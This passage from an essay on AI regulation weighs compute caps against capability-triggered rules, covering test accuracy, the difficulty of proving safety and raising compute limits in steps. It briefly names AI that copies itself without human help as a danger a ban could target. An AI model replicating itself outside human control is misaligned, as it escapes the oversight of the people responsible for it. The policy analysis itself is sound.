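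The limit is better if X is more than 120, which is 12 times the benefit of a safe system. If tests caught nine dangerous systems in ten, X would have to be more than 600. The choice therefore depends on how bad the disaster would be and on whether danger or safety is easier to prove. Even if two governments believed the same test results, one worried mainly about costly cyberattacks could reasonably prefer a trigger and one worried about human extinction a limit.

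The calculation also leaves out how long it takes to prove that a system is safe. If no developer could ever prove this, the early limit would become a permanent ban. Finke notes that some restrictions, such as a ban on AI that can copy itself without human help, might need no condition for relaxing them because they would target the danger itself. Governments would then have to test for capabilities, with all the difficulties of an if-then commitment.

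Governments could combine the two designs by raising a compute limit in small steps and testing models after each one. They might allow training runs of up to 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, study the resulting models for a year and then decide whether to allow 10²⁵. Each step would produce evidence about systems only slightly weaker than the next ones, which is more useful than evidence from much smaller models. The tests would still miss a danger that first appeared between two steps, and better algorithms could make new models more capable even if governments kept the limit where it was.
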